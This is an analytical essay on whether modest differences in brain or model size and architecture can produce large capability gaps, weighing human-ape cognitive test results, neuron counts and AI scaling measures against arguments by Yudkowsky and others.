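# How modest changes in architecture and scale can produce large capability gaps between minds

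## The claim and the terms it uses

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago, and their brains follow the same general plan. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans write, do algebra, run hospitals and have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees do none of these things. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this contrast as evidence about minds in general. They reason that if a fairly small difference between two brains goes with a very large difference in ability, then a fairly small change to an artificial mind might have a similarly large effect.

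Psychologists argue over the same contrast for their own reasons. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, trace human uniqueness to a quantitative increase in the brain's overall capacity to process information, where most theories credit some special ability or bias. The argument about AI does not depend on their being right, but it needs something of the kind to be true. Its steps are these:

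1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ modestly in size and structure.
2. The gap in capability between humans and chimpanzees is very large.
3. So modest changes to a mind can produce large gaps in capability.
4. Engineers can change artificial minds more freely than evolution can change brains.
5. So gaps of this kind are possible above the human level.

Capability here means what a system can do across a range of tasks, given stated time and resources. A capability gap is a difference in capability between two systems, measured on a named scale.

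The move from apes to minds in general depends on an unlisted assumption that the differences between the brains caused the gap. Larger populations, or knowledge inherited from earlier generations, might explain much of it instead. And freedom to change artificial minds does not take them above the human level unless some of the changes still available increase ability as much as those that separated humans from chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, denies that they do, because he regards the human-chimpanzee gap as a step from zero to one that cannot be repeated. Both conclusions also concern only what can happen. One good case is enough to show that a modest change can open a large gap, but not how often this happens.

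### Brains and networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires an electrical pulse when their combined effect is large enough. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron acts on another, and experience can strengthen or weaken it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates that the human brain has about a hundred billion neurons and between a hundred trillion and a quadrillion synapses. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, which carries out much of perception, planning and language.

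An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through many simple units, which loosely resemble neurons. The units sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers. Most of them determine how strongly one unit acts on another, roughly as a synapse does in a brain. Training sets the parameters, usually by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction reduces the network's errors on its data. Inference is running the trained network. Both require computation, or "compute", which engineers count in arithmetic operations.

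Scale is the quantity of what makes up a mind: neurons or synapses in a brain, and parameters, data and computation in a network. Architecture is how the parts are arranged and connected. The two can be hard to separate. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play the board game Hex, ranging from one layer of one unit to eight layers of 1,024 units each. Widening a layer adds parts, while adding a layer also lengthens the chain of steps between input and output.

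### From a 2008 essay to a 2025 book

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the comparison in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He drew intelligence as a long line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a great deal of empty space to the right. People tend to picture a shorter scale that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Distances on Yudkowsky's line represent differences in brain design. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and that a chimpanzee is much further from either of them than they are from each other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far to the right.

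Yudkowsky made the fuller argument five years after the essay, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which asks whether the returns grow or dwindle when a machine uses its intelligence to improve itself. Human evolution was part of his evidence, and he used it cautiously. The fourfold difference in brain size "tells us very little", he wrote, because most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly algorithmic, meaning that they lie in the procedures the brain runs. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, into a human, evolution would probably have taken much less time. He did conclude that five million years of improvement had not required a hundredfold larger brain, which counts against any theory on which each equal step in cognition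 needs several times more hardware than the last.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There they emphasize size much more. They write that the main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger, and that humans run a bigger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. They infer at least one threshold, a point at which a small change in an input produces a disproportionate change in what a system can do. They compare this to nuclear fission. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 further neutrons, by Yudkowsky's figure, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team stopped the reaction. If that average had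 been slightly below one, the reaction would have levelled off.

For AI, the supplement allows that a model three or four times larger might be all it takes, then adds, "Or maybe not!" The alternative is that it could take an entirely new architecture and a decade of scientific work. The supplement does not claim to know which change in the human brain mattered. It lists communication, abstraction, a mixture of many factors, and something nobody has thought of as possibilities. Another section, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, adds that an observer could hardly tell from the brains alone which kind of primate would reach the Moon.

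The 2013 and 2025 versions are slightly at odds. If most of the difference is algorithmic, human and chimpanzee brains may work quite differently despite modest differences in size and visible anatomy, since a large reorganisation of fine wiring could be invisible in a dissection. The case for AI would then rest more on finding better designs than on building bigger copies of existing ones.

Carlsmith gives reasons to think that artificial minds can change more freely than brains. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Artificial systems have neither limit, and they are far easier to edit and copy.

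### Why "large" and "modest" need a scale

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) offers several ways to measure the distance between minds: the evolutionary work it took to produce the difference, the number of neurons, measurable differences in brain structure, and performance on various tasks. The essay claims that, by any of these measures, the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. But measures can disagree, and a reader who switches between them can make almost any gap look big or small. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. The two species are far apart in number of neurons but about level in control over other species.

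"Modest" has the same problem. The brain difference counts as small in the 2025 argument, but Yudkowsky counted it as large in the 2008 drawing because he was comparing it with differences among people. In AI, a factor of four is small. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters at its full release, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. On that estimate, the parameter count grew by a factor of about 1,200 in four years, equivalent to about five fourfold increases.

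Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that general intelligence comes in degrees along a great many dimensions, which can't be combined into one number without arbitrary choices. They imagine sorting all cognitive tasks into types, weighting each type, and adding up a system's scores. Someone else could always choose equally plausible weights and get a very different total. If they are right, and the reasoning seems hard to fault, then "humans are far above chimpanzees" is incomplete without a task and a unit. This doesn't defeat the argument about AI, but it means that evidence for a large gap on one measure cannot substitute for evidence on another.

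### Four ways to measure a gap

The simplest measure for animals is the number of trials a learner needs to master a task. In one experiment, bonobos (close relatives of chimpanzees) had to distinguish a yellow square followed by a blue one from the reverse order. Human participants learned this immediately, according to European Scientist's *Learning sequential information separates humans from other primates*. Genetic Literacy Project's *Why do humans have language and other animals apparently don’t?* (2026) reports that the bonobos had not learned it after 2,400 trials. The experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on the gap, and only for this task.

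A tester can instead set many tasks and measure the share that each side solves. The result depends on which tasks are chosen. Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The two groups performed very similarly on problems about the physical world, but the children did far better on social ones, as *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts. The share also has a ceiling, so two systems that solve nearly every task will look alike even if they differ greatly on problems outside the set.

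Contests have no such fixed list of problems, because each player sets the difficulty for the other. Suppose player A has strength *a* and player B has strength *b*, and A wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The Elo rating used in chess puts this strength on a logarithmic scale. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) uses 400 × log₁₀ of the strength, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The system assumes that if A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Jones points out that this assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings carry no information.

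A capability gap can also be measured by the extra resources the weaker side would need to match the stronger. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, in the range between random and perfect play. A network with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. By the same slope, a network with ten times the compute should win about 95 per cent of games, and one with a hundred times about 99.7 per cent. The second advantage is ten times as large in compute but adds only about five percentage points to the win rate. The weaker side can also compensate with more compute at inference. On a nine-by-nine board, a network with a tenth of the training compute needed about fifteen times the inference compute to play equally well. For some pairs of minds, no amount of extra resources may be enough.

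A small calculation shows how far these measures can pull apart. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider a task of *n* steps, every one of which must succeed. If each step fails independently with probability *ε*, the longest task that a system completes with probability *q* has

*n* = log(*q*) / log(1 − *ε*)

steps. Take one system that fails on 1 per cent of steps and another that fails on 0.1 per cent. On ten-step tasks the first succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the second 99 per cent, which looks close. Now ask for the longest task that each completes half the time. The answers are 69 steps and 693. The gap in resources is of another order altogether. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute, under one well-known formula for language models. Cutting it tenfold takes a little over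 three halvings, so the first system would need about three million times its compute to catch up. Real steps are not independent, and nobody should trust the last figure closely, but the pair of systems has not changed from one line to the next.

Which figure matters depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues describe one software engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours and cares about accuracy within that interval, and another who wants the AI to complete the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. As expensive and cheap models both improve, the first engineer will notice less and less difference between them, while the second may keep noticing a difference indefinitely.

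### One mind and a whole population

Individual capability is what one mind can do unaided, and collective capability is what a population can do with its inherited knowledge and tools. The Moon landing, the usual illustration of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, is an example of collective capability. No engineer on the Apollo programme could have designed and built the rocket alone, much less worked out the physics and metallurgy from nothing. Going by the oldest known fossils, *Homo sapiens* had existed for some 300,000 years before the 1969 landing, and the earliest members of the species had no rockets. Accumulated knowledge and tools, along with a larger population, account for most of the difference between those early humans and the people of 1969, and must also account for some of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

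Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that there are many more humans than chimpanzees and that humans communicate far better, so any share of human achievement credited to population or writing cannot also be credited to larger brains and better algorithms. But he added that chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Collective capability depends on what individuals can grasp, which makes it hard to divide the credit. Carlsmith considers the opposite case and thinks it plausible that a single human without education or help would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

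The distinction between individual and collective capability matters for the first two steps of the argument. The modest difference in size and structure is between individual brains, so its effect should be judged by the gap in individual capability. The Moon landing is not a measure of that gap because it was a collective achievement. AI systems blur the distinction, since a language model learns from human writing and so starts with part of humanity's collective knowledge in its parameters.

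## How humans and other apes compare on the same tests

Apes and people take these tests alone, so their scores are a better measure of individual capability than achievements like rockets or hospitals. But adult humans' scores also reflect language and years of schooling, so some researchers test children who are too young to read. Others count how many attempts each species needs to learn something arbitrary, such as picking the odd object out of three. The gap looks uneven across the tests with toddlers and much wider in the counts of attempts.

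### One battery for apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. No earlier study in comparative psychology had tested so many great apes, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The chimpanzees lived in two African sanctuaries and were ten years old on average. The orangutans came from a care centre in Indonesia. The children came from a medium-sized German city and had been talking for about a year. None of the participants had done the tasks before, and each spent three to five hours on them over several days, with the same experimenter throughout.

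The aim was to decide between two explanations of human cognition. If humans have more general intelligence than apes, toddlers should lead by about the same margin on every kind of problem. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, toddlers should lead on social problems and be roughly level with apes on physical ones. The ten physical tasks involved remembering where food was, tracking it out of sight, comparing quantities and working out causes. The six social tasks included copying a solution, using signals about hidden food, following a person's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

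Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks the children scored 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. These results fit the second explanation well, and Herrmann and colleagues concluded that they did not support the first.

Results on the individual tasks were more mixed. Chimpanzees were better than children at following food while the cups over it swapped places (70 per cent against 57) and far better at using a stick to pull in a reward (74 against 23). Children were better at inferring from a noise where the food was (85 against 61) and at judging which tool would work (71 against 61). Among the social tasks, the two species did equally well at pointing to the cup that held a reward. The widest gap in the battery was in learning from a demonstration, where children scored 86 per cent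 and chimpanzees 10.

That last task strongly affects the totals because each domain score is an average of three scales, and the demonstration task, with just three trials, makes up one social scale by itself. Without it, the children's social lead over chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. Without the stick task, which had only one trial per participant, the physical scores are no longer tied, with children at about 73 per cent and chimpanzees at 67. The children's social lead is still clearly larger than their physical lead, but the contrast is much less stark than in the headline figures.

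Guessing also narrows the gaps between the physical scores. Participants could score by luck on nine in ten of the physical tasks, but on only a third of the social ones. If a task has two cups and a participant who doesn't know the answer picks one at random, a score of 61 per cent means knowing the answer on about 22 per cent of trials. A score of 85 per cent means knowing it on about 70 per cent, roughly three times as often.

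The children led on the social tasks and on the causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues therefore suggested, as an alternative explanation, that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts and intentions. They also accepted that a different battery of tests could have given different results.

### Later tests with the same tasks

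Another study supports the rough equality on physical tasks. Barth and Call (2006), in *Tracking the displacement of objects*, hid objects under cups for 24 great apes and 24 children aged 30 months. The apes and children did about equally well on most of the six tasks, but the apes again did better on the one in which the cups changed places. Call worked on both studies, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that bonobos later performed similarly to chimpanzees on the full battery.

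Apes did poorly at learning from a demonstration in Herrmann's task, but the task gave participants only one attempt at each of three problems, so it would have missed most slower learning. Tennie (2010) found that children copied what they had seen on the first trial, while apes showed some copying only in an average over several trials. The number of steps in a solution also matters. In a puzzle-box experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-step and two-step solutions from others, but only children aged three to four learned the three-step one.

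Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and to several kinds of bird. To tighten the procedure, *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* added control conditions for baboons and macaques, and *The lemur baseline* doubled the trials on tasks where the animal chooses between hiding places, so that the reward appeared equally often in each.

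The results from other species raise doubts about the battery as a measure of how far apart minds are. In the monkey study, baboons and macaques scored about the same as apes, and ravens have done so too. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a test of 37 parrots from four species, which matched chimpanzees on the social tasks and did worse on the physical ones. But the parrots often performed no better than chance, although the same species had done well in earlier studies. If parrots performing at chance match chimpanzees, the social tasks are probably too hard, or too geared to humans, to distinguish between non-human species. And if monkeys with much smaller brains score about the same as apes, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weak evidence that their physical reasoning is the same.

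Some recent work uses the battery to compare members of the same species. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* (2025) uses the scores of 99 chimpanzees to look for links between cognition and the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. It provides no evidence about the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

### How many trials each species needs

In an odd-one-out task, the participant sees three objects, two of them alike, and finds food by choosing the third. The objects keep changing, so the participant must learn the rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees reached 90 per cent accuracy after 2,208 trials and monkeys after 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds 96. The younger children's figure is about an eleventh of the chimpanzees', not a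 fifth as their review states. The six-year-olds' figure is about a twenty-third, close to the twentieth given in the review.

Both ratios are rough. The chimpanzee figure comes from an experiment published in 1966 and the children's from another published in 1967. The 1966 experiment had only three chimpanzees and three monkeys, and the two groups' results overlapped. The number of trials needed also depends heavily on the procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) cite a related task on which apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060. The children's 203 trials would be an advantage of about three to one over those apes, but the children did not do that version of the task.

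Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996) used non-verbal methods designed for monkeys to test children and adults on the standard odd-one-out task. Children of around seven and eight did as well as adults, but those younger than about six did worse. The three-to-five-year-olds who needed 203 trials were therefore probably well short of adult ability, and a comparison of adults from both species might show a wider gap.

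The results are similar for learning to tell "same" from "different". Ferry, Hespos and Gentner (2015) report that chimpanzees need 150 to 500 trials and three-year-olds fewer than 24. In a harder task, participants see a pair of identical items and must match it to another pair of identical items that look nothing like the first two. Only 6 of 29 baboons learned this, after an average of 21,000 trials. Four-year-olds did it in eight trials without feedback.

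This apparently enormous difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because baboons are monkeys, not apes, and young children aren't reliably good at this kind of matching. In other experiments, three- and four-year-olds failed a version with two items in each array, and children didn't succeed reliably until six. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a study in which apes did about as well as three-year-olds. The same child can do very well or very badly depending on how the experimenter presents the problem, and so, presumably, can a chimpanzee.

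Tests on sequences show a more consistent gap between the species. One analysis, which Cantlon and Piantadosi summarise, pooled 108 experiments on 14 species. Humans came close to perfect accuracy in 10 trials, while pigeons took 300 trials to reach 95 per cent and then hardly improved over the next 2,000. In a separate comparison using tones, humans needed 30 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and macaques needed 400. None of these figures is for a non-human ape, so the bonobos that failed to learn the order of two coloured squares are more direct evidence.

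### Pictures and numerals

People could remember more than 2,500 different pictures after looking at them over about five hours. Baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000 pictures, and pigeons took 700 sessions to learn 1,000. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who compare these results, give an estimate that humans have fifty times the memory capacity of baboons.

The difference in speed is striking, but the fiftyfold figure is less well supported. The baboons learned more pictures than the people did in their single session. The fiftyfold ratio seems to depend on a separate estimate that a person could remember 200,000 pictures, since a fiftieth of that is 4,000, about the number the baboons learned. If so, it compares an extrapolated human limit with what baboons actually learned. This comparison, too, is with monkeys, so it provides little direct evidence about apes.

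In a well-known test of short-term memory, numerals flash up briefly at different places on a touchscreen, and the participant must then press those places in numerical order. In the sessions that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, chimpanzees were generally within the human range with five numerals. With six, chimpanzees were right 65 per cent of the time and humans 80 per cent, although some people cite this task as one where chimpanzees beat humans.

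The chimpanzees had far more practice than the humans. They trained for a year, in four sessions a week of 50 trials each, or roughly 10,000 trials, while the human score comes from two testing sessions. Memory training can improve people's performance substantially, so equal practice would probably have raised the human score. The numeral task is good evidence that a trained chimpanzee can remember several positions after a very brief look, but poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people.

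Humans have a clearer advantage on other memory tests. In the card game where players turn over two cards at a time to find pairs, chimpanzees and macaques could keep track of fewer than four cards, while humans could keep track of twelve.

### Language in apes and children

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues studied language comprehension in a human child and in Kanzi, a bonobo trained to communicate with people. Kanzi could understand spoken sentences and tell them apart. But Cantlon and Piantadosi report that he had trouble with phrases that join two things, such as "the ball and the cup", and that his own utterances were shorter on average than a two-year-old's.

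The gap between a trained ape and a small child in understanding simple requests is one of degree. But Kanzi was a single ape with exceptional training, and two-year-olds are still near the start of their language learning. Trained animals can learn hundreds of words or symbols, while human adults know tens of thousands.

Learning symbols can also change how an ape performs on other tests. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" were better at judging whether two pairs showed the same relation than chimpanzees that had not. Children under four likewise often succeed only when an adult gives them a word for the relation. Part of the apparent difference in reasoning may therefore come from whether the participant has a label for the relation.

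### What else differs between the participants

No choice of age gives a fair comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Testing toddlers mostly avoids the effects of schooling, but toddlers are much less developed than the chimpanzees they are compared with, which makes the human advantage look smaller than it is among adults. Testing adults avoids this problem, but human adults have had years of practice at following instructions and solving arbitrary puzzles. That probably makes the human advantage look larger than it would be without the help of culture.

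Adults can also rehearse a sequence by silently naming its items. To limit this, researchers have had participants tap a series of locations. Humans remained above chance with up to six locations, while baboons managed only three or four consistently. Verbal rehearsal therefore can't easily explain the whole difference, at least between humans and monkeys.

Motivation seems to explain less than one might expect. Herrmann and colleagues measured how readily each participant approached unfamiliar objects and people. The apes were bolder than the children, and boldness was not related to social scores in any species. But bolder apes did better on the physical tasks, so timidity may have slightly lowered some apes' scores on them.

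A more serious worry is that the experimenters were all human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that apes do better with a partner of their own species. But they also mention that domestic dogs beat chimpanzees on social tasks and lose to them on physical ones. Dogs have long been selected for life with people, so the social tasks must partly measure how well an animal is attuned to humans, which gives human children an obvious advantage.

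The chimpanzees and children were also raised differently. Tchimpounga, one of the two chimpanzee sanctuaries, houses orphans, according to *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries*. Every child in the battery came to the laboratory with a parent.

These problems make any single ratio hard to trust, but they don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. They would not easily explain both the chimpanzees' success with the swapped cups and the bonobos' failure with two coloured squares. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* summarises the review by Cantlon and Piantadosi as showing that people did better on virtually all the simple tasks. That is too strong if "people" includes toddlers. The human advantage seems small or absent on some tasks that need only a moment's attention to a few objects, but it is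 often very large on tasks that require learning an arbitrary rule or keeping track of an order.

In the table below, "nil" includes cases where the apes did better. "Moderate" means both species succeeded to some degree, but humans did clearly better or learned faster. "Total" means the apes failed within the trials they had, though they might have succeeded with more.

| Task | Humans | Other apes | Gap |
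|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering where food is | Toddlers: 91% | Chimpanzees: 95% | Nil |
| Following food as cups swap places | Toddlers: 57% | Chimpanzees: 70% | Nil (apes ahead) |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | Toddlers: 23% | Chimpanzees: 74% | Nil (apes ahead; one trial each) |
| Recalling five flashed numerals | Little practice | Chimpanzees generally within the human range after a year's practice | Nil (unequal practice) |
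| Recalling six flashed numerals | 80% | Chimpanzees: 65% | Moderate (unequal practice) |
| Inferring from a noise where food is | Toddlers: 85% | Chimpanzees: 61% | Moderate |
| Working out what someone intends | Toddlers: 85% | Chimpanzees: 59% | Moderate |
| Learning the odd-one-out rule | Ages 3–5: 203 trials; age 6: 96 | Chimpanzees: 2,208 trials | Moderate (both learn, at very different speeds) |
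| Copying a demonstrated solution at the first attempt | Toddlers: 86% | Chimpanzees: 10% | Close to total |
| Copying a three-step puzzle-box solution | Some children aged 3–4 succeeded | No chimpanzee succeeded | Total |
| Telling yellow-then-blue from blue-then-yellow | Learned immediately | Bonobos: not learned after 2,400 trials | Total |

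## Brain size and the number of neurons

A cow's brain weighs about 400 grams, roughly as much as a chimpanzee's, as the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel notes in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). An elephant's brain weighs three times as much as a human's. Weight alone is therefore a poor guide to what an animal can do. The number of neurons seems a better guide, because neurons do the processing and two brains of equal weight can hold very different numbers of them.

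Carlsmith uses the figure of 100 billion neurons for the human brain, which has no clear origin. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls an informal survey in which senior neuroscientists mostly believed the figure but could not name a source. Nobody published a direct count for the whole human brain until 2009.

### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

The older method, stereology, involves slicing the brain, counting cells in small windows under a microscope and scaling up. It can go wrong if the windows are too few or too small, because neurons are packed more densely in some regions than in others. The newer method avoids this by destroying the structure first. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it as follows:

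1. They cut half of the brain into blocks, including 148 blocks of cortex, and weighed them.
2. They ground each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells and releases their nuclei.
3. They stained the DNA with a fluorescent dye and shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread.
4. They counted the nuclei in four tiny samples and multiplied the average density by the total volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gave the number of cells.
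5. They added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells. The share of nuclei that carried it gave the number of neurons.

*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that the antibody misses a few kinds of neuron, but that these neurons are too few to affect totals for large regions. The method also gives counts similar to those from other methods. For the chimpanzee's primary visual cortex, *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports 658 million neurons with this method and 695 million with stereology.

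The small number of brains is a bigger problem. The 2009 study found an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Another team used the same counting method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference.

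Estimates for the human cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The usual figures of 86 billion for the brain and 16 billion for the cortex are best treated as rough, but their advantage is that researchers used the same method for most of the animal counts.

### Why primate brains hold so many neurons

Within an order of mammals, brain mass *M* rises with the number of neurons *N* roughly as *M* ∝ *N*^*k*. Herculano-Houzel gives *k* as 1.06 for primates and 1.55 for rodents. With ten times as many neurons, a primate brain is about 11 times heavier and a rodent brain about 35 times heavier. The average neuron, including its branches, is larger in rodent brains that have more neurons, but stays about the same size across primates.

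The capybara, the largest living rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs only 52 grams but has 3.7 billion. A capybara would need about 54 times as many neurons to match the human total of 86 billion. By the rodent rule, its brain would be 54^1.55, or roughly 480, times heavier, and would weigh about 36 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel gives a figure of 35 kilograms, almost four times the weight of the largest brain she knows of.

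That result shouldn't be taken too literally, because it extends the rule far beyond the brain size of any real rodent. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues have since studied a wide range of non-primate mammals and found that brain mass grows as the number of neurons raised to the power of only 1.29. By that rule, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 6 or 7 kilograms, no more than some whales' brains. The evidence for a primate advantage is stronger in the cortex, where the non-primate exponent is 1.58. At that rate, a cortex with 16 billion neurons, as many as the human cortex has, would weigh roughly 20 kilograms, while the human cortex weighs 1.2 kilograms.

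Humans fit the primate rule fairly well, so in its number of neurons the human brain is an enlarged primate brain and not a new type. A typical primate brain of 1.5 kilograms should have 93 billion neurons, close to the 86 billion found in humans. Its cortex should have about 25 billion, but the human cortex has only 16 billion.

### Cortical neurons and cognition across species

The table combines counts with estimates from the scaling rules. The elephant and whale figures each come from one animal.

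| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.57 kg | 33 billion (estimate) | 8–10 billion (estimate) |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 28 billion (estimate) | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

By these figures, the human brain is a little over three times as heavy as the chimpanzee's and has about three times as many neurons. The human cortex has only about two and a half times as many neurons as the chimpanzee's. The modest difference cited in the argument about AI is therefore slightly smaller when measured in cortical neurons, although the human count is uncertain and the true ratio could be higher or lower.

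Elephants show that the total number of neurons in a brain doesn't by itself determine cognitive ability. In 2013 Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans had more neurons than any other animal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that an elephant had three times as many. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, where they may be involved in using the trunk or in low-frequency communication. The elephant's cortex had only about a third as many neurons as a human's. The paper concluded that cortical neurons are the ones that matter for cognition. That is reasonable given what the cortex does, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had previously favoured the combined count for cortex and cerebellum, so the elephant result isn't an independent test of the narrower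 view.

Other cases fit the narrower view quite well. Humans come first, followed by the great apes. Elephants have slightly fewer cortical neurons than chimpanzees, and *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes them as less able to use tools or recognise themselves in mirrors. Herculano-Houzel cites an analysis of non-human primates in which absolute brain size predicted cognitive ability better than brain size relative to the body. Gorillas outperform capuchins, even though capuchins have much larger brains for their bodies.

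Whales are an important test because counts of their cortical neurons disagree so much. Earlier stereological studies gave 12.8 billion for the minke whale and over 37 billion for the pilot whale, which is more than twice the human number. If the pilot whale figure were right, either pilot whales would have remarkable hidden abilities or cortical neuron number would be a poor guide to cognition. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that those studies sampled too little. The minke study examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per sampling window. Its count of non-neuronal cells, which are more numerous, was much closer to the count by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues.

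This criticism is convincing, and members of the same group had predicted that even the pilot whale would have only about 3 billion cortical neurons. Still, they counted the neurons in half of one whale's brain, and the result supports a theory that one of them has defended for years. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 6 to 11 billion for whales or elephants, still below its range of 12 to 16 billion for humans.

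Some species don't fit the rule that more neurons bring greater cognitive ability. Gorillas probably have more cortical neurons than chimpanzees, yet wild chimpanzees use tools far more. Baboons have 2.9 billion cortical neurons, less than half the chimpanzee's number, and ravens, whose brains weigh only about 15 grams, must also have far fewer than chimpanzees. Both still matched chimpanzees on Herrmann's battery, though it seems to separate non-human species poorly. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also report that neuron number tracks cognitive ability among birds, so the rule may work better within birds or within primates than across the two groups.

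Neuron counts may be less reliable for comparing different groups of animals, partly because their neurons differ. The minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer sites for receiving signals than those of the giraffe, a distant relative with a much smaller brain, so a whale's 3 billion neurons may do less than a baboon's.

The differences in capability that are hardest to explain by neuron counts alone are among primates. A gorilla has roughly three times as many cortical neurons as a baboon, and a human has not quite twice as many as a gorilla, yet most people would say that the gap in capability is far greater between gorillas and humans. Herculano-Houzel suggests, without a measurement to support it, that abilities might grow exponentially with the number of neurons because neurons work in combination, or that there might be a threshold once a brain can process enough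 information. Differences in wiring or culture could also produce this pattern.

### What limits brain size

Brains use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, whatever the neurons' size, according to the chapter in *In the Light of Evolution*, which bases this estimate on six species from mice to humans. At that rate, a human brain would use 516 kilocalories a day, about a quarter of the body's total, and a chimpanzee's would use about 170. The difference of roughly 350 kilocalories has to come from eating more or using less energy elsewhere in the body.

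A wild ape has to spend more hours feeding to get more food, and those hours are already limited. A large body also needs more food. Herculano-Houzel therefore proposes that great apes could sustain either very large bodies or very large brains, but not both, and notes that no known fossil has a gorilla-sized body and a human-sized brain.

Cooking may have eased this limit for human ancestors, since cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat. The chapter links cooking to a near doubling in the number of neurons between *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and *Homo sapiens*. But it estimates 62 billion neurons for *Homo erectus* and 86 billion for *Homo sapiens*, an increase of only about 40 per cent. Cooking could still have contributed to this smaller increase.

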